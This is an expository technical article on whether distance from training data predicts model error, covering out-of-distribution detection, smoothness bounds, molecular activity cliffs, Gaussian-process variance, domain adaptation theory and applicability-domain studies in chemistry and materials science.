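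Real data usually cause fewer problems than random points. According to *Foundations of Vector Retrieval* (2024), embeddings tend to lie near a surface that has far fewer dimensions than each embedding has numbers. Neighbours can also be informative when noise makes up most of the distance, according to *The Curse Revisited* (2021). Beyer and colleagues name clustered data as an exception to their result, provided the new input falls inside a cluster. This should suit a monitor, because familiar inputs will have close neighbours, unlike inputs outside every cluster. The monitor fails when an unfamiliar input lands inside a cluster, and whether that happens depends on the features in the representation.

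### The model's representation or a separate one

Distance can be measured in the target model's own features, which its answer depends on. An external monitor has no access to these features, but experiments with them show how much it loses. Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95% accuracy, then gave it pictures of dogs, which it could only misclassify. The Mahalanobis distance in its features detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537, barely better than chance. The network gave dogs almost the same features as cats, because separating cats from vehicles had not required a feature that separates cats from dogs.

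The same problem affects larger networks. Li and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet and tested them on photographs from categories outside ImageNet's 1,000, on textures, and on pictures of plants and animals. For each network and collection, they trained a simple classifier on features labelled by source, although a real monitor would not have those labels. On the harder collections, even this classifier could not separate the two groups cleanly. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for any method that uses these features. That is slightly too strong, because their classifier was limited to a flat boundary and a curved one might separate the groups better.

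Where the features did contain the difference, the monitor had trouble detecting it. Li and colleagues found the main directions of variation in the combined data and kept the number that gave the best result, which raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for one collection made detection worse on the others, so a designer who doesn't know what kind of unusual input will arrive cannot know which directions to keep. Results improved only slowly with model size. With the largest model they tried, a version of DINOv2, a network pretrained on a huge and varied collection of images, the classifier that had the answers still fell more than 5 percentage points short of perfect on the out-of-category photographs.

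*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) found a similar gap in 19 settings, using signals that included how a network's features change when parts of it are switched off. A classifier with labels reached an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without labels matched it. The choice of reference examples also matters. One detector scored 0.326, well below chance, at picking out memos from a collection of documents. Memos were in the training data and among the detector's reference examples, so ranking them as familiar was correct. When Balachandran removed them from both and retrained the network, the score rose to 0.911. An outsider who has to guess at the training data may choose reference examples that lack a kind of input the model learned from, and the monitor could then wrongly flag that input.

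A separate representation can catch some of what the model's features miss. Yang, Kar and colleagues (*Domain Feature Collapse*, 2025) compared the two on collections that each came from a single domain, such as satellite images or slides of colon tissue. They trained a classifier on two thirds of the categories in each collection, then tested monitors on two kinds of unfamiliar image: those from other domains and those from the missing categories. The monitors measured how far each image was from the nearest training images, using either the classifier's features or those of a DINOv2 network not trained on the collection. The table gives the average AUROC over ten collections.

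| Features used | Images from other domains | Missing categories, same domain |
|---|---|---|
| Separate network (DINOv2) | 0.996 | 0.651 |
| The classifier's own | 0.911 | 0.761 |
| Separate network first, then the classifier's own | 0.992 | 0.758 |

Yang and colleagues explain the first column with a theorem. If every training image is a tissue slide, knowing that an image is a slide does not help predict its category, so a network that compresses its input as far as possible will discard that information. A handwritten digit may then look like one of the tissue types. Real networks compress less than the theorem assumes, which fits the classifier's score of 0.911, well above chance. The metric also matters, since replacing nearest-neighbour distance with Mahalanobis distance raised that score to 0.944.

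An external monitor with the training images could use the separate network, but not the combination in the last row. It would detect a digit sent to a tissue classifier almost every time. It would do much worse on a tissue type missing from the training data, because DINOv2's features are not specialised for telling tissue types apart. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* that new categories are also harder to detect using distances in a model's own features. One reason is that some outlying training images lie closer to the new categories than to familiar images.

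A separate representation also causes false alarms over differences that the model ignores without harm. Designers often want a classifier to give the same answer when an object moves within the picture or a hospital replaces its scanner. A monitor whose features change with the scanner will flag every new scan, even if the classifier reads them all correctly. In Guérin and colleagues' work, the classifier still got four out of five of the brightened photographs right, so a monitor that flagged them all would mostly raise false alarms. In such cases, a monitor that used the model's own features would raise fewer false alarms, because those features would hardly change.

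A model can safely ignore a difference between inputs only if it doesn't change the correct answer. Brightening a photograph of a truck does not change the correct label, but the small differences between a cat and a dog do. Distance does not distinguish these cases in either representation. Someone has to identify which differences matter, by choosing features known to affect the answer or by marking which of the model's past answers were wrong.

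## The argument that distance predicts error, premise by premise

The argument for using distance as a warning has three premises: the target model is accurate on a training example, the true answer changes little over a short distance, and the model's answer also changes little over that distance. If all three are true, the model must also be fairly accurate on inputs close to that example. But any of the premises can be false, and the argument covers only inputs near the training data.

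### The smoothness bound

Write f for the true answer, f̂ for the model's answer, x₀ for a training example, and d for the distance from x₀ to a new input x in the monitor's representation. A smooth function has a limit on how steeply it can rise or fall, known as its Lipschitz constant. Call this limit L_truth for f and L_model for f̂. Between x₀ and x, the truth can move by at most L_truth × d and the model's answer by at most L_model × d. In the worst case they move apart, and both movements add to the error that the model already makes at x₀:

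|f(x) − f̂(x)| ≤ |f(x₀) − f̂(x₀)| + (L_truth + L_model) × d

Suppose the model's error at the training example is 0.1, both limits are 1, and the distance is 0.2. Then the error at x is at most 0.1 + (1 + 1) × 0.2 = 0.5. When the answer is a category, it changes abruptly rather than gradually, so the same reasoning applies to the probability of each category instead.

The inequality holds for every training example, so each one gives a cap on the error, and a monitor can use the lowest cap, as *Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients* (2023) does. The nearest example does not always give the lowest cap. If the error can change by at most 2 per unit of distance, an example 0.2 away that the model misses by 0.5 gives a cap of 0.5 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.9, while an example 0.3 away that it misses by 0.1 gives a cap of 0.1 + 2 × 0.3 = 0.7.

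These premises limit the error near the data, but they don't show that the model is wrong on distant inputs. At a distance of 5, the cap in the example is 10.1, but the actual error could be zero. Climaco and Garcke (2023), in *On minimizing the training set fill distance in machine learning regression*, found a similar difference between the cap and the actual error in practice. They proved that the largest expected error is at most an amount proportional to the distance from the most isolated input to its nearest training example, plus terms for label noise and training error. They then chose training sets that kept this distance small. The largest error was far lower than with other selection methods, but in some cases the average error was no better than with random selection.

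To turn a distance into a cap on the error, a monitor also needs either the two limits or a single limit on how fast the error changes. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (2020), which plans safe motions using a learned model of how a machine moves, estimates the single limit from the slopes of the error in a sample. It fits an extreme-value distribution to those slopes and picks an estimate that is high enough with a probability the user chooses. The estimate applies only in a trusted region around the data. It also requires knowing the model's errors at many points, so a monitor that has only the input and the training data has to assume a limit.

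### Cliffs in the truth

Activity cliffs, in which a small change to a molecule causes a large change in its effect, contradict the premise that the truth changes slowly. *Scalable (Enantioselective) Syntheses of Novel 3-Methylated Analogs of Pazinaclone, (S)-PD172938* describes a drug candidate that blocks the enzyme PLD2. Adding one methyl group, a carbon atom with three hydrogens, lowered the concentration at which it works 590-fold, from 11,800 to 20 nanomolar.

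On a base-ten logarithmic scale that is a change of 2.8 units. If the two molecules are 0.1 apart in the monitor's representation, L_truth must be at least 28. The smoothness bound still holds with this value, but it is too loose to be useful, because at a distance of 0.3 it allows an error of more than 8 units, or a factor of over 100 million.

Potency can jump because it depends on the protein as well as the drug. If the drug fitted into a rigid protein, adding a methyl group would strengthen the binding by a factor of about 3 to 3.5, according to *Binding Affinity Determination in Drug Design*. Adding one to an inhibitor of the protein p38α strengthened the binding 208-fold. Simulations suggest that the methyl group keeps the protein closed around the drug, and that without it a loop of the protein swings open and releases the drug. A list of the drug's fragments contains no information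 about that loop.

Large cliffs are rare among pairs of similar molecules. Hu and Bajorath (2020), in *Data set of activity cliffs with single-atom modification*, collected 54,052 pairs that differed only in the type or position of a single atom. In 1,514 of these pairs (2.8%), potency differed at least 100-fold. But a molecule is usually similar to many others, and one cliff is enough to make distance misleading. Van Tilborg, Alenicheva and Grisoni (2022), in *Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs*, counted similar pairs with at least a 10-fold difference as cliffs, and found that 7% to 52% of molecules were on one, depending on the protein. All 24 machine learning methods they tested did poorly on these molecules. On average, about nine in ten of the molecules had a cliff partner in the training portion of the same data set, so a distance monitor would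 have accepted them as familiar.

How often similar inputs have very different true values also depends on what the model predicts. Dablander, Hanser and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring QSAR models for activity-cliff prediction*, looked at pairs of molecules that share a core and differ at one site. For dopamine receptor D2, a target of antipsychotic drugs, 1.3% of the pairs differed at least 100-fold in potency. For factor Xa, a target of blood thinners, 8.9% did. A monitor that measures only the distance between molecules would treat a close neighbour as equally good evidence for both proteins, although it is much weaker evidence for factor Xa.

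The two molecules of a cliff could be far apart in a different representation, and the property being predicted would then vary smoothly with distance again. But to build such a representation, a chemist would have to know which small changes to a molecule matter for that protein.

### Cliffs in the model

The model's answer can also change sharply between two nearby inputs that have the same correct answer. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the model change its answer. In an image, the alteration can be too small for a person to notice and still work, because a network can add up tiny changes in many thousands of pixels into a large change in its output. The altered image is still very close to the original, so a monitor that measures distance in pixels will accept it. Random changes of the same size rarely change the model's answer, so the weakness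 is most serious when someone is trying to fool the model.

Developers can limit how steep a network is. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, which can stretch distances by at most a factor computable from those weights. The whole network can stretch distances by at most the product of the layers' factors, so ten layers with a factor of 2 each could stretch them by a factor of up to 1,024. Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh (2025), in *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*, rescale the weights during training to keep each layer's factor below a chosen value. This lets them compute a cap on the network's error that grows with distance, though they still have to assume a limit on how steep the true function is.

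An outsider cannot check the factors without the weights, but the developer could publish the limit. A low limit forces errors where the true values change sharply over a short distance. If L_model is 1, the model's answers for the two PLD2 inhibitors, which are 0.1 apart, can differ by at most 0.1 units. The true values differ by 2.8, so the model must miss at least one of them by 1.35 or more, even if both are in the training set.

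### Wrong labels

The smoothness bound starts from the model's error against the true answer at x₀, but a training set contains only recorded answers. Suppose the recorded answer is off by 1 and the model reproduces it to within 0.1. The true error at x₀ could then be as large as 1.1, which raises the cap in the worked example from 0.5 to 1.5.

Chemical data contain errors of this size. When Dablander and colleagues found several measurements of one molecule, they averaged the measurements if they agreed to within a factor of ten and otherwise discarded the molecule. This removed 174 molecules for dopamine receptor D2 and 21 for factor Xa. The check cannot find errors in the measurements of molecules that were measured only once.

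A wrong label is hard to tell from a cliff without more measurements. According to Dablander and colleagues, modellers sometimes dismiss cliffs as measurement errors, and deleting them can remove valuable information. The distinction matters less for a monitor, because predictions near either are risky. A monitor that has the training labels can flag an input whose nearest neighbours have very different labels from one another, however close they are to the input.

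### Accurate far from the data

Even if every premise holds, a model can still be accurate far from its training data. In the leverage example, a straight line fitted to the squares of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 missed by 23 at 8. If those values are the areas of squares, a model that has learned to multiply the side by itself predicts the correct area, 64, and will be just as accurate for a side of 80. The range check, leverage and the distance to the nearest neighbours correctly reject the input 8 for the straight line, but they also reject it for the model that gets the area right.

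The training data don't prove that the law continues beyond their range. If the property equalled the area up to 5 and then stayed at 25, the training examples would be identical, but the second model would be off by 39 at 8. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the general result that two problems can agree on all the training data and disagree elsewhere, so no method that learns only from those data can guarantee a low error on both.

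Knowledge from outside the data, in this case geometry, justifies trust in the area model. A distance monitor doesn't use such knowledge, so its flag on a distant input means only that the training data are not enough to justify trusting the answer. How often such answers are wrong depends on the model and the task. For instance, the models predicted clearance by rat liver enzymes about as accurately for the unusual protein degraders in Novartis's data as for other molecules.

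### Gaussian-process variance

Some models attach their own measure of uncertainty to each prediction. A Gaussian process does so with a kernel, k(x, x′), which expresses how similar its user expects the answers at two inputs to be. The variance of its prediction at x is

s²(x) = k(x, x) − kₓᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹kₓ

Here K is the table of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, kₓ is the list of kernel values between x and each training input, σ² is the variance of the measurement noise, and I is the identity matrix. If the default guess is zero, the prediction is kₓᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y, where y is the list of observed answers. *Boundary Variance Inflation Causes Acquisition Bias in Gaussian Processes* (2026) points out that the predictive variance, unlike the prediction, does not depend on y.

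The simplest case has one training example, no noise and the kernel exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between two inputs. Then k(x, x) and K are both 1, and the formula reduces to

s² = 1 − exp(−d²)

The variance is 0.22 at a distance of 0.5, 0.63 at a distance of 1 and 0.98 at a distance of 2, whether the laboratory measured a value of 5 or 500. It never exceeds 1, its value with no data, so it is almost the same at a distance of 10 as at 1,000.

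An external monitor can therefore compute this variance from the training inputs alone, but the variance is another measure of distance. *GP-Recipe* (2025), which applies Gaussian processes to fluid simulations, suggests that simpler distances might work as well with less effort. It also reports that other researchers made the variance much more informative by scaling it with the local slope of the data. This fits the smoothness bound, in which the same distance allows a larger error where the true function is steep.

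In practice, users fit the kernel's parameters to the observed answers, so the answers have some influence on the variances. *Multilevel Gaussian Processes with Applications to Inverse Problems* (2026) shows that one of these parameters, the overall scale, multiplies every variance by the same factor. Fitting it can make the variances more realistic in size, but it doesn't change their ranking or a monitor's AUROC.

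The variance matches the prediction's expected squared error only if the kernel describes the truth correctly. It also has a worst-case meaning, which *Lengthscale Estimation for the Gaussian Kernel and Deterministic Response Functions* (2026) reviews. Each kernel has a norm, which measures how large and rough a function is. The square root of the variance is the largest error that the best possible prediction can make on any function with a norm of at most 1. In the one-example case, this largest error is about 0.8 at a distance of 1. If the truth had a norm of 10, the error could reach 8, but the variance would still be 0.63. At short distances the square root is almost equal to d, which gives the same limit, proportional to distance, as the smoothness bound.

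Both interpretations concern the Gaussian process's own predictions. If the target model is a neural network, a monitor's Gaussian process estimates how hard the answer is to infer from the training inputs, and the network may do better or worse than that estimate suggests.

The Gaussian kernel, used in the one-example case, is also prone to overconfidence. *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel* (2026) explains that this kernel assumes the function is so smooth that data from one small area seem to determine it everywhere. With the training example at 0 and the new input at 1, the variance is 0.63. Adding a second training example at −0.5 lowers the variance to 0.43, although this example is farther from the new input than the first. The two examples together indicate a slope, and the Gaussian process assumes that the slope continues.

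A slope found in the training data does not always continue beyond it. A material's behaviour, for example, changes abruptly at a phase transition such as the melting of ice. *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression* (2026) tests a Gaussian process trained on one side of a transition by having it make predictions for the other. Within the training region, the variance matched the squared error well. Beyond the transition, the squared error was about ten times the variance on one problem and five times on another. The variance still rose where the error rose, so it could have been used to rank inputs, but a threshold based on its size would have let too many errors through. Measuring the error directly took a lot of data. On one of the problems, an estimate from twenty labelled points was less than half the true error more often than not.

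### Error on a new population of inputs

The bounds so far concern one input at a time. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, bound a classifier's average error when all its inputs come from a new population, as when a spam filter trained on one group's email starts to serve someone else. In words, the error on the new population is at most the error on the old one, plus a distance between the two populations, plus the combined error of the best single classifier for both. In symbols, for a classifier h,

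ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

where S is the population that supplied the training data, T is the new one, and ε is the error rate on each. If the error on S is 5%, half the distance is 10% and λ is 2%, the error on T is at most 17%. (The full theorem adds an allowance for estimating the distance from samples.)

The distance d depends on the classifiers that the learning method can choose from. Any two of them disagree at some rate on S and at some rate on T, and d is twice the largest difference between these two rates for any pair. To see why the bound holds, let h* be the classifier whose errors on S and T have the lowest sum, λ. On T, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where h and h* disagree. They disagree on T at most ½d more often than on S, and on S they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. The error of h on T is therefore at most its error on S plus ½d plus λ.

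A monitor can estimate the distance without labels by training a classifier to tell the two sets of inputs apart. The better the classifier does, the greater the distance. Ben-David and colleagues did this for models that tell favourable product reviews from unfavourable ones. The more a category of training reviews differed from clothing reviews, the higher the error on clothing reviews, so the distance was useful for ranking the categories. But for models trained on reviews of books or DVDs, the estimated distance alone was well above ½, the error rate of a coin toss, so it was useless as an upper limit on the error.

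No monitor can estimate λ from inputs alone, because λ includes the error of h* on the new population, which can't be measured without correct answers from that population. Anyone who had enough of those answers could measure the target model's error directly. For the product reviews, Ben-David and colleagues assumed that λ was negligible, since a classifier that counts favourable and unfavourable words should work for any product. For spam, λ can be large. Suppose two people receive the same kinds of email but disagree about whether 20% of it is spam. The distance is zero, but λ is at least 0.2, and a filter that is perfect for one of them is wrong 20% of the time for the other.

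A small distance does not guarantee low error, even when the same rule determines the correct answer in both populations. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes cases that meet both conditions, yet the classifier a method learns is probably wrong more than half the time on the new population. This can happen when the rule is too complicated for any one of the available classifiers to follow in both populations, which makes λ large.

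### Recognising foreign inputs

Suppose a monitor has the more modest task of recognising inputs from a source other than the training data. It sees familiar inputs in advance but no foreign ones. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proved that under several sets of conditions no method can learn to do this reliably, however many familiar inputs it has. For instance, if the two sources can produce the same input, no detector can always identify where it came from.

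Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that the task is not possible in general, even when the two sources never overlap. Any finite sample of familiar inputs is consistent with infinitely many pairs of sources. For example, a monitor that has seen 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 cannot tell whether the familiar inputs are all the numbers from 1 to 5, which would include 2.5, or only whole numbers, in which case 2.5 may be foreign.

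Extra assumptions make the task possible. If a gap wider than some known distance τ separates foreign inputs from familiar ones, a monitor can safely accept everything within τ of a training example and reject the rest. With enough training examples, it will wrongly reject very few familiar inputs. This is the nearest-neighbour rule that chemists use, with τ as the cut-off. The theorem requires a known τ, but chemists set their cut-offs by convention, using the spacing of the training molecules, and that spacing is not evidence of where foreign molecules begin.

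If the sources do not overlap, it is also enough for the density of either one to change gradually. When there are two or more descriptors, it is not enough by itself to assume that the familiar inputs fill a region without dents, such as a convex hull. That assumption is enough if the familiar inputs also have a density, but then nobody can say in advance how many examples the monitor will need.

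Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do well on standard benchmarks because those benchmarks happen to satisfy conditions like these. Many of the benchmarks take their foreign images from categories clearly separate from the familiar ones. A detector's score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how it will do where foreign inputs differ only slightly from familiar ones.

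## Does distance predict error for molecules and materials?

Distance can warn of errors only if the true answers and the model's answers both change slowly enough, and whether they do for real molecules has to be tested by experiment. *Similarity to Molecules in the Training Set Is a Good Discriminator* (Sheridan, Feuston and colleagues at the drug company Merck, 2004) found that a molecule's similarity to the training set was a good guide to how accurately a QSAR model would predict it. According to Tetko and colleagues, accuracy in that study hardly depended on the choice of descriptors or modelling method. This is encouraging for an external monitor, which usually has to work without knowing either.

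### Disagreement among models

Tetko and colleagues compared 14 measures on their twelve toxicity models. Five research groups had built eleven of the models from the same training molecules, and the twelfth averaged the other eleven. The researchers applied every measure to every model, including measures that a group had designed for its own model. For each pairing, they sorted 449 new molecules by the measure, divided them into sets of at least 30, and calculated the spread (standard deviation) of the errors in each set. With a good measure, the errors are small in the sets at one end and large in those at the other. The researchers then used a statistical test to check whether the separate spreads described the errors better than a single spread for all the molecules.

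The table gives results for seven of the measures. Each of the first two is the standard deviation of several models' predictions for the same molecule.

| Measure | Average rank among 14 (1 is best) | Models, out of 12, on which it failed the test |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among the eleven models | 1.1 | 0 |
| Disagreement among 100 neural networks | 2.5 | 0 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours, Dragon descriptors | 5.4 | 0 |
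| Leverage, first linear model | 6.3 | 0 |
| Tanimoto distance, fragments | 6.8 | 0 |
| Leverage, second linear model | 11.1 | 2 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours, fragments | 12.1 | 11 |

Distance to the nearest neighbours passed the test on all twelve models when molecules were represented by descriptors from the program Dragon, but on only one when they were represented by fragment counts. Averaging may explain part of the difference, because the Dragon version averaged the distances from 542 models and the fragment version used the distance from just one.

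Leverage predicted error poorly even for the linear model it came from, the second one in the table. The spread of that model's errors was 0.50 in the group with the lowest leverage and 0.66 in the group with the highest. Toxicity is on a base-ten logarithmic scale, so these are typical errors of about 3.2-fold and 4.6-fold. Disagreement among the eleven models separated a group with an error spread of 0.36 (about 2.3-fold) from one with a spread of 1.2 (about 16-fold). Disagreement is therefore much more useful for deciding which predictions to trust or which molecules to test in the laboratory.

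The top-ranked measure had an advantage that an external monitor lacks, because the eleven models it compared included the one being judged. If the other ten predict 3 and the judged model predicts 5, the disagreement is 0.6 instead of 0, so the measure partly reflects how unusual the judged model's answer is. The second-ranked measure, which used the German group's 100 neural networks, is better evidence for external monitors. With the top measure excluded, it ranked first for ten of the twelve models, including models built with entirely different descriptors and methods.

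Disagreement among the networks also separated large errors from small ones in an older toxicity model that Tetko and colleagues did not build. That model uses two descriptors, one for how readily a molecule dissolves in fat and one for how readily it accepts electrons. Its developers had found that distance from the centre of the training data did not separate its large errors from its small ones. They had also left eight badly predicted molecules out of their fit, and the networks' predictions disagreed strongly for five of them.

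An outsider could therefore train an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are compared or combined, and use its disagreement to judge a model whose internals the outsider cannot inspect. The outsider would need the measured values for the training molecules as well as their structures. The ensemble's score for a molecule is also the same whichever model is being judged, so it can find only the errors that models trained on those data tend to share. In this study, different models tended to make their larger errors on the same molecules.

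Disagreement between networks depends on the measured answers as well as on distance from the training set. Tetko and colleagues explain it by distance, arguing that networks disagree about structures that are rare in the training set because few examples constrain their predictions. But networks can also disagree about a molecule with many close neighbours if those neighbours have very different toxicities. Disagreement therefore detects some inputs that are hard but not unusual, which a distance measure would miss.

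Ranking errors was easier than predicting their size. Tetko and colleagues converted each measure into an expected error, using errors on the training molecules, each predicted by models that had not seen it. They tested these estimates on 339 of the new molecules. Disagreement among the eleven models gave an average expected error of 0.65, compared with an actual average of 0.49. The neural networks came closer, at 0.53, but their estimates beat a single error spread for all molecules on only six of the twelve models. Leverage from the first linear model beat it on three, one version of nearest-neighbour distance on one, and the other measures on none.

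The test molecules were also much more familiar than the chemicals that regulators need to assess. The networks estimated expected errors below 0.38 for 67% of the training molecules, but for only 10% of the 48,774 substances in the European inventory. Repeated measurements of reactive chemicals vary by about 0.38. The networks disagreed by more than one logarithmic unit on over a quarter of the inventory but on only two training molecules, so there was almost no evidence of how large the errors are when disagreement is that high.

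In *Applicability domains for classification problems*, Sushko, Novotarskyi and colleagues (2010) repeated the comparison with 30 models that predict the result of the Ames test. Ensemble-based measures again did consistently better than the others. A monitor using them could accept predictions for 30% to 60% of all the compounds (its coverage) with about 90% accuracy, which is roughly how often two laboratories agree on the test.

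### Novelty against confidence

A novelty measure scores how unusual an input is without using the target model, while a confidence measure comes from the model's own output. For a classifier, confidence usually reflects how far the input is from the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. Suppose a model trained on the toy molecules at 1 to 5 has learned that those above 3 are toxic. A novelty measure flags a new molecule at 8 because it is unlike the training molecules, even though it is far from the boundary. A confidence measure flags one at 3.1, which is close to the training molecules but so near the boundary that a small error in the boundary would put it in the wrong class.

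*Efficiency of different measures for defining the applicability domain of classification models* (Klingspohn, Mathea and colleagues, 2017) compared confidence measures with seven novelty measures on six kinds of classifier and ten data sets of 186 to 7,747 molecules. The confidence measures had better average ranks than all the novelty measures for every kind of classifier. One of the classifiers was a random forest, which averages the answers of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the descriptors. Its own class probability ordered the predictions significantly better than chance on all ten data sets. The best novelty measure, based on the angle between lists of descriptors, did so on five data sets, and the three Tanimoto measures did so on none.

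Novelty measures did better with a classifier that predicts from the nearest training molecules. The average straight-line distance to five neighbours beat chance on eight of the ten data sets for this classifier and on four for the random forest. This fits the idea that distance is more useful when the model also relies on distance.

Klingspohn and colleagues report AUROCs as high as 1.00, but these largely reflect the classifier's accuracy rather than how well the reliability scores detect errors. They ranked the molecules from most reliably positive to most reliably negative, and measured how often a truly positive molecule ranked above a truly negative one. This ranking puts every predicted positive above every predicted negative, so even a random reliability score does well. Its AUROC is the average of the classifier's sensitivity (the share of positives it identifies) and specificity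 (the share of negatives it identifies). On data for the blood-clotting protein factor Xa, with a random forest as the classifier, a novelty measure reaches 0.97, but a random score reaches 0.95.

The published numbers can be converted. If A is the reported value, A₀ the value for a random score and A₁ the highest possible value, then

AUROC for errors = ½ + ½ × (A − A₀)/(A₁ − A₀)

The result is the probability that the measure ranks an error as less reliable than a correct answer with the same predicted class, averaged over the two classes. For the random forest on the Ames data, A₀ is 0.797 and A₁ is 0.959.

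| Measure | Reported value | AUROC for errors |
|---|---|---|
| The forest's own probability | 0.87 | about 0.73 |
| Angle between descriptor lists | 0.81 | about 0.54 |
| Tanimoto distances | 0.78 | about 0.45 |

Confidence was therefore moderately useful for predicting error on these data, and novelty was close to useless. A user who ranked the molecules by the forest's own probability could accept the most reliable 30% and keep the error rate below 10% throughout that group. When the molecules were ranked by the novelty measures, the error rate hardly changed from one end of the ranking to the other.

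An external monitor has no access to the target model's probability, but if it has the labeled training data, it can train a classifier and use that classifier's probability instead. Klingspohn and colleagues did not test whether one classifier's confidence predicts another's errors. The results of Tetko and colleagues suggest that it might, since disagreement among the neural networks predicted the errors of other kinds of models.

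The test design also favoured confidence. Klingspohn and colleagues randomly split nine of the ten data sets into five parts, and predicted each part with a model trained on the other four. A molecule's closest relative in the data set then has about a four in five chance of being in the training set, and the chance that its three closest relatives are all missing is below 1%. Few test molecules could be far from the training set, so the comparison mostly shows which measure works better on familiar molecules.

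### Molecules far from the training set

*Molecular Similarity-Based Domain Applicability Metric Efficiently Identifies Out-of-Domain Compounds* (2019) describes a case in which a score based on similarity to all the training molecules identified large errors that disagreement within an ensemble missed. The ensemble predicted melting points, for which chemists have large training sets. For most molecules, disagreement rose as similarity to the training set fell. But for molecules with little or no similarity to any training molecule, disagreement fell again, even though the errors were large.

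Models can agree on a prediction without good evidence for it. Suppose the trees in a random forest split on whether a molecule contains various fragments, and a new molecule contains none of them. Every tree then follows its "no" branches, and the trees may all predict similar default values. Separately trained neural networks may differ more on such a molecule, but this isn't guaranteed.

The same study then used random forests on four other data sets, with a small share of the test molecules deliberately chosen from outside the training domain. Similarity identified unreliable predictions much better than disagreement did for those molecules, while disagreement was slightly but consistently better for molecules inside the domain. This explains much of the difference between the studies' results, because Klingspohn and colleagues tested mostly familiar molecules. A monitor with access to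 the training data could use both measures, first rejecting molecules that resemble nothing in the training set and then ranking the rest by disagreement.

A model's confidence can also become less reliable with distance from the training data. *ToxLens*, which predicts eleven kinds of toxicity, split its data by clusters of similar molecules, a harder test than a random split, and sorted the test molecules into quarters by similarity to the nearest training molecule. The average gap between the model's stated probabilities and the actual frequencies was 0.08 in the most similar quarter and 0.13 in the least similar. A confidence threshold that suits familiar molecules may therefore let through too many errors on unfamiliar ones.

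The model's ability to rank toxic molecules above harmless ones, measured by AUROC, also fell with distance, but by very different amounts across tests. For binding to part of the oestrogen receptor, AUROC fell from 0.96 in the most similar quarter of molecules to 0.71 in the least similar. For the Ames test, which checks whether a chemical causes mutations, it changed little, possibly because a few well-known reactive groups cause many mutations and a model can recognise such a group in an otherwise unfamiliar molecule. Some of the unevenness is probably noise, since several tests had few toxic molecules in each quarter. Still, using one similarity cut-off for all eleven predictions would give a different reliability for each.

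### Materials

Materials scientists often have only a few hundred or a few thousand measurements, so many of their predictions fall in thinly covered regions. Askanazi and Grinberg (2023), in *Distance-based Analysis of Machine Learning Prediction Reliability for Datasets in Materials Science*, studied seven materials data sets and five others, on subjects such as bicycle rentals and energy use. They combined the distances dⱼ from a new example to all the training examples into one number,

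D = 1 / Σ(1/dⱼ)

which is small when many training examples are close. Two neighbours at a distance of 1 give a D of 0.5, and four give 0.25. When the researchers sorted the test examples by D into equal groups, the average error rose with D in eleven of the twelve data sets. The rise was smooth in about half of them and fluctuated strongly in the others. The exception was a data set on the area burned by forest fires, where the features probably say too little about the outcome for nearby training examples to help.

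The trend often depended on removing correlations between the features. A material's average atomic number and average atomic mass, for instance, carry nearly the same information, so an ordinary distance counts a difference in them twice. Askanazi and Grinberg subtracted from each feature the part that the other features already accounted for, and gave more weight to features that mattered more to the model. In four data sets, this turned a weak or absent trend into a strong one, so some studies that found distance useless may have measured it badly. Removing the correlations had a much larger effect than the weighting and requires only the training inputs, so an external monitor could get most of the benefit without the weights, which come from the target model.

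Schultz and colleagues tested kernel density on four materials data sets and one artificial one, with four kinds of model for each. Besides splitting the data at random, they withheld whole clusters of similar examples from training to get distant test examples. They counted a prediction as in domain if its error was smaller than the typical error from always guessing the average, which is a lenient limit. They then sorted the test examples by density into ten groups. In 16 of the 20 combinations of data set and model, a density cut-off perfectly separated the groups with acceptable average errors from the rest. This result is less impressive because they chose each cut-off using the same ten groups. Errors also generally grew as density fell, and that trend does not depend on the cut-off.

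Single predictions were harder to sort. To choose a cut-off, Schultz and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines the share of accepted predictions that are in domain with the share of in-domain predictions that are accepted. In 7 of the 20 cases, the cut-off with the best F1 score accepted essentially everything. They regard scores above 0.7 as good, but if 62% of predictions are in domain, accepting every prediction gives 2 × 0.62/(1 + 0.62) = 0.77 without using density. A measure that covers all possible cut-offs is fairer to the method, and by that measure density did better than no information in all 20 cases, though only slightly in some.

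Distance predicts error better for groups of predictions than for single ones, partly because of chance. A model that usually makes large errors in some region will occasionally be nearly right there, and distance can't be used to predict when. Distance is therefore better suited to deciding which kinds of material a model should be used on than to catching individual mistakes. Irrelevant features make both tasks harder. On one data set, the F1 score was about 0.09 higher with 25 or 50 features than with larger sets of up to 1,000.

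A kind of material that a chemist considers new may still be close to the training data in the representation. Schultz and colleagues labelled the lanthanides, a family of metals, out of domain for one data set, but found them closer to the training data than expected. They also describe earlier research that used kernel density to re-examine published tests of extrapolation, meaning prediction beyond the training data. Many of the supposedly new materials were in regions with plenty of training data, so the models were only interpolating when they predicted those materials. Errors generally rose where there was little or no training data. A good score on a test labelled extrapolation is therefore weak evidence that a model can be trusted far from its data.

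### How drugs fit into proteins

Neural networks such as AlphaFold3 predict how a small molecule, called a ligand, sits in a protein, which helps chemists design drugs. In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) tested four such models on Runs N' Poses, a benchmark of 2,600 protein-ligand structures released after the models' training data ended. They found that the models largely memorise ligand positions from their training data. According to a review on PREreview, a site for comments on new papers, accuracy fell even when the ligand's position differed only slightly from one in the training data.

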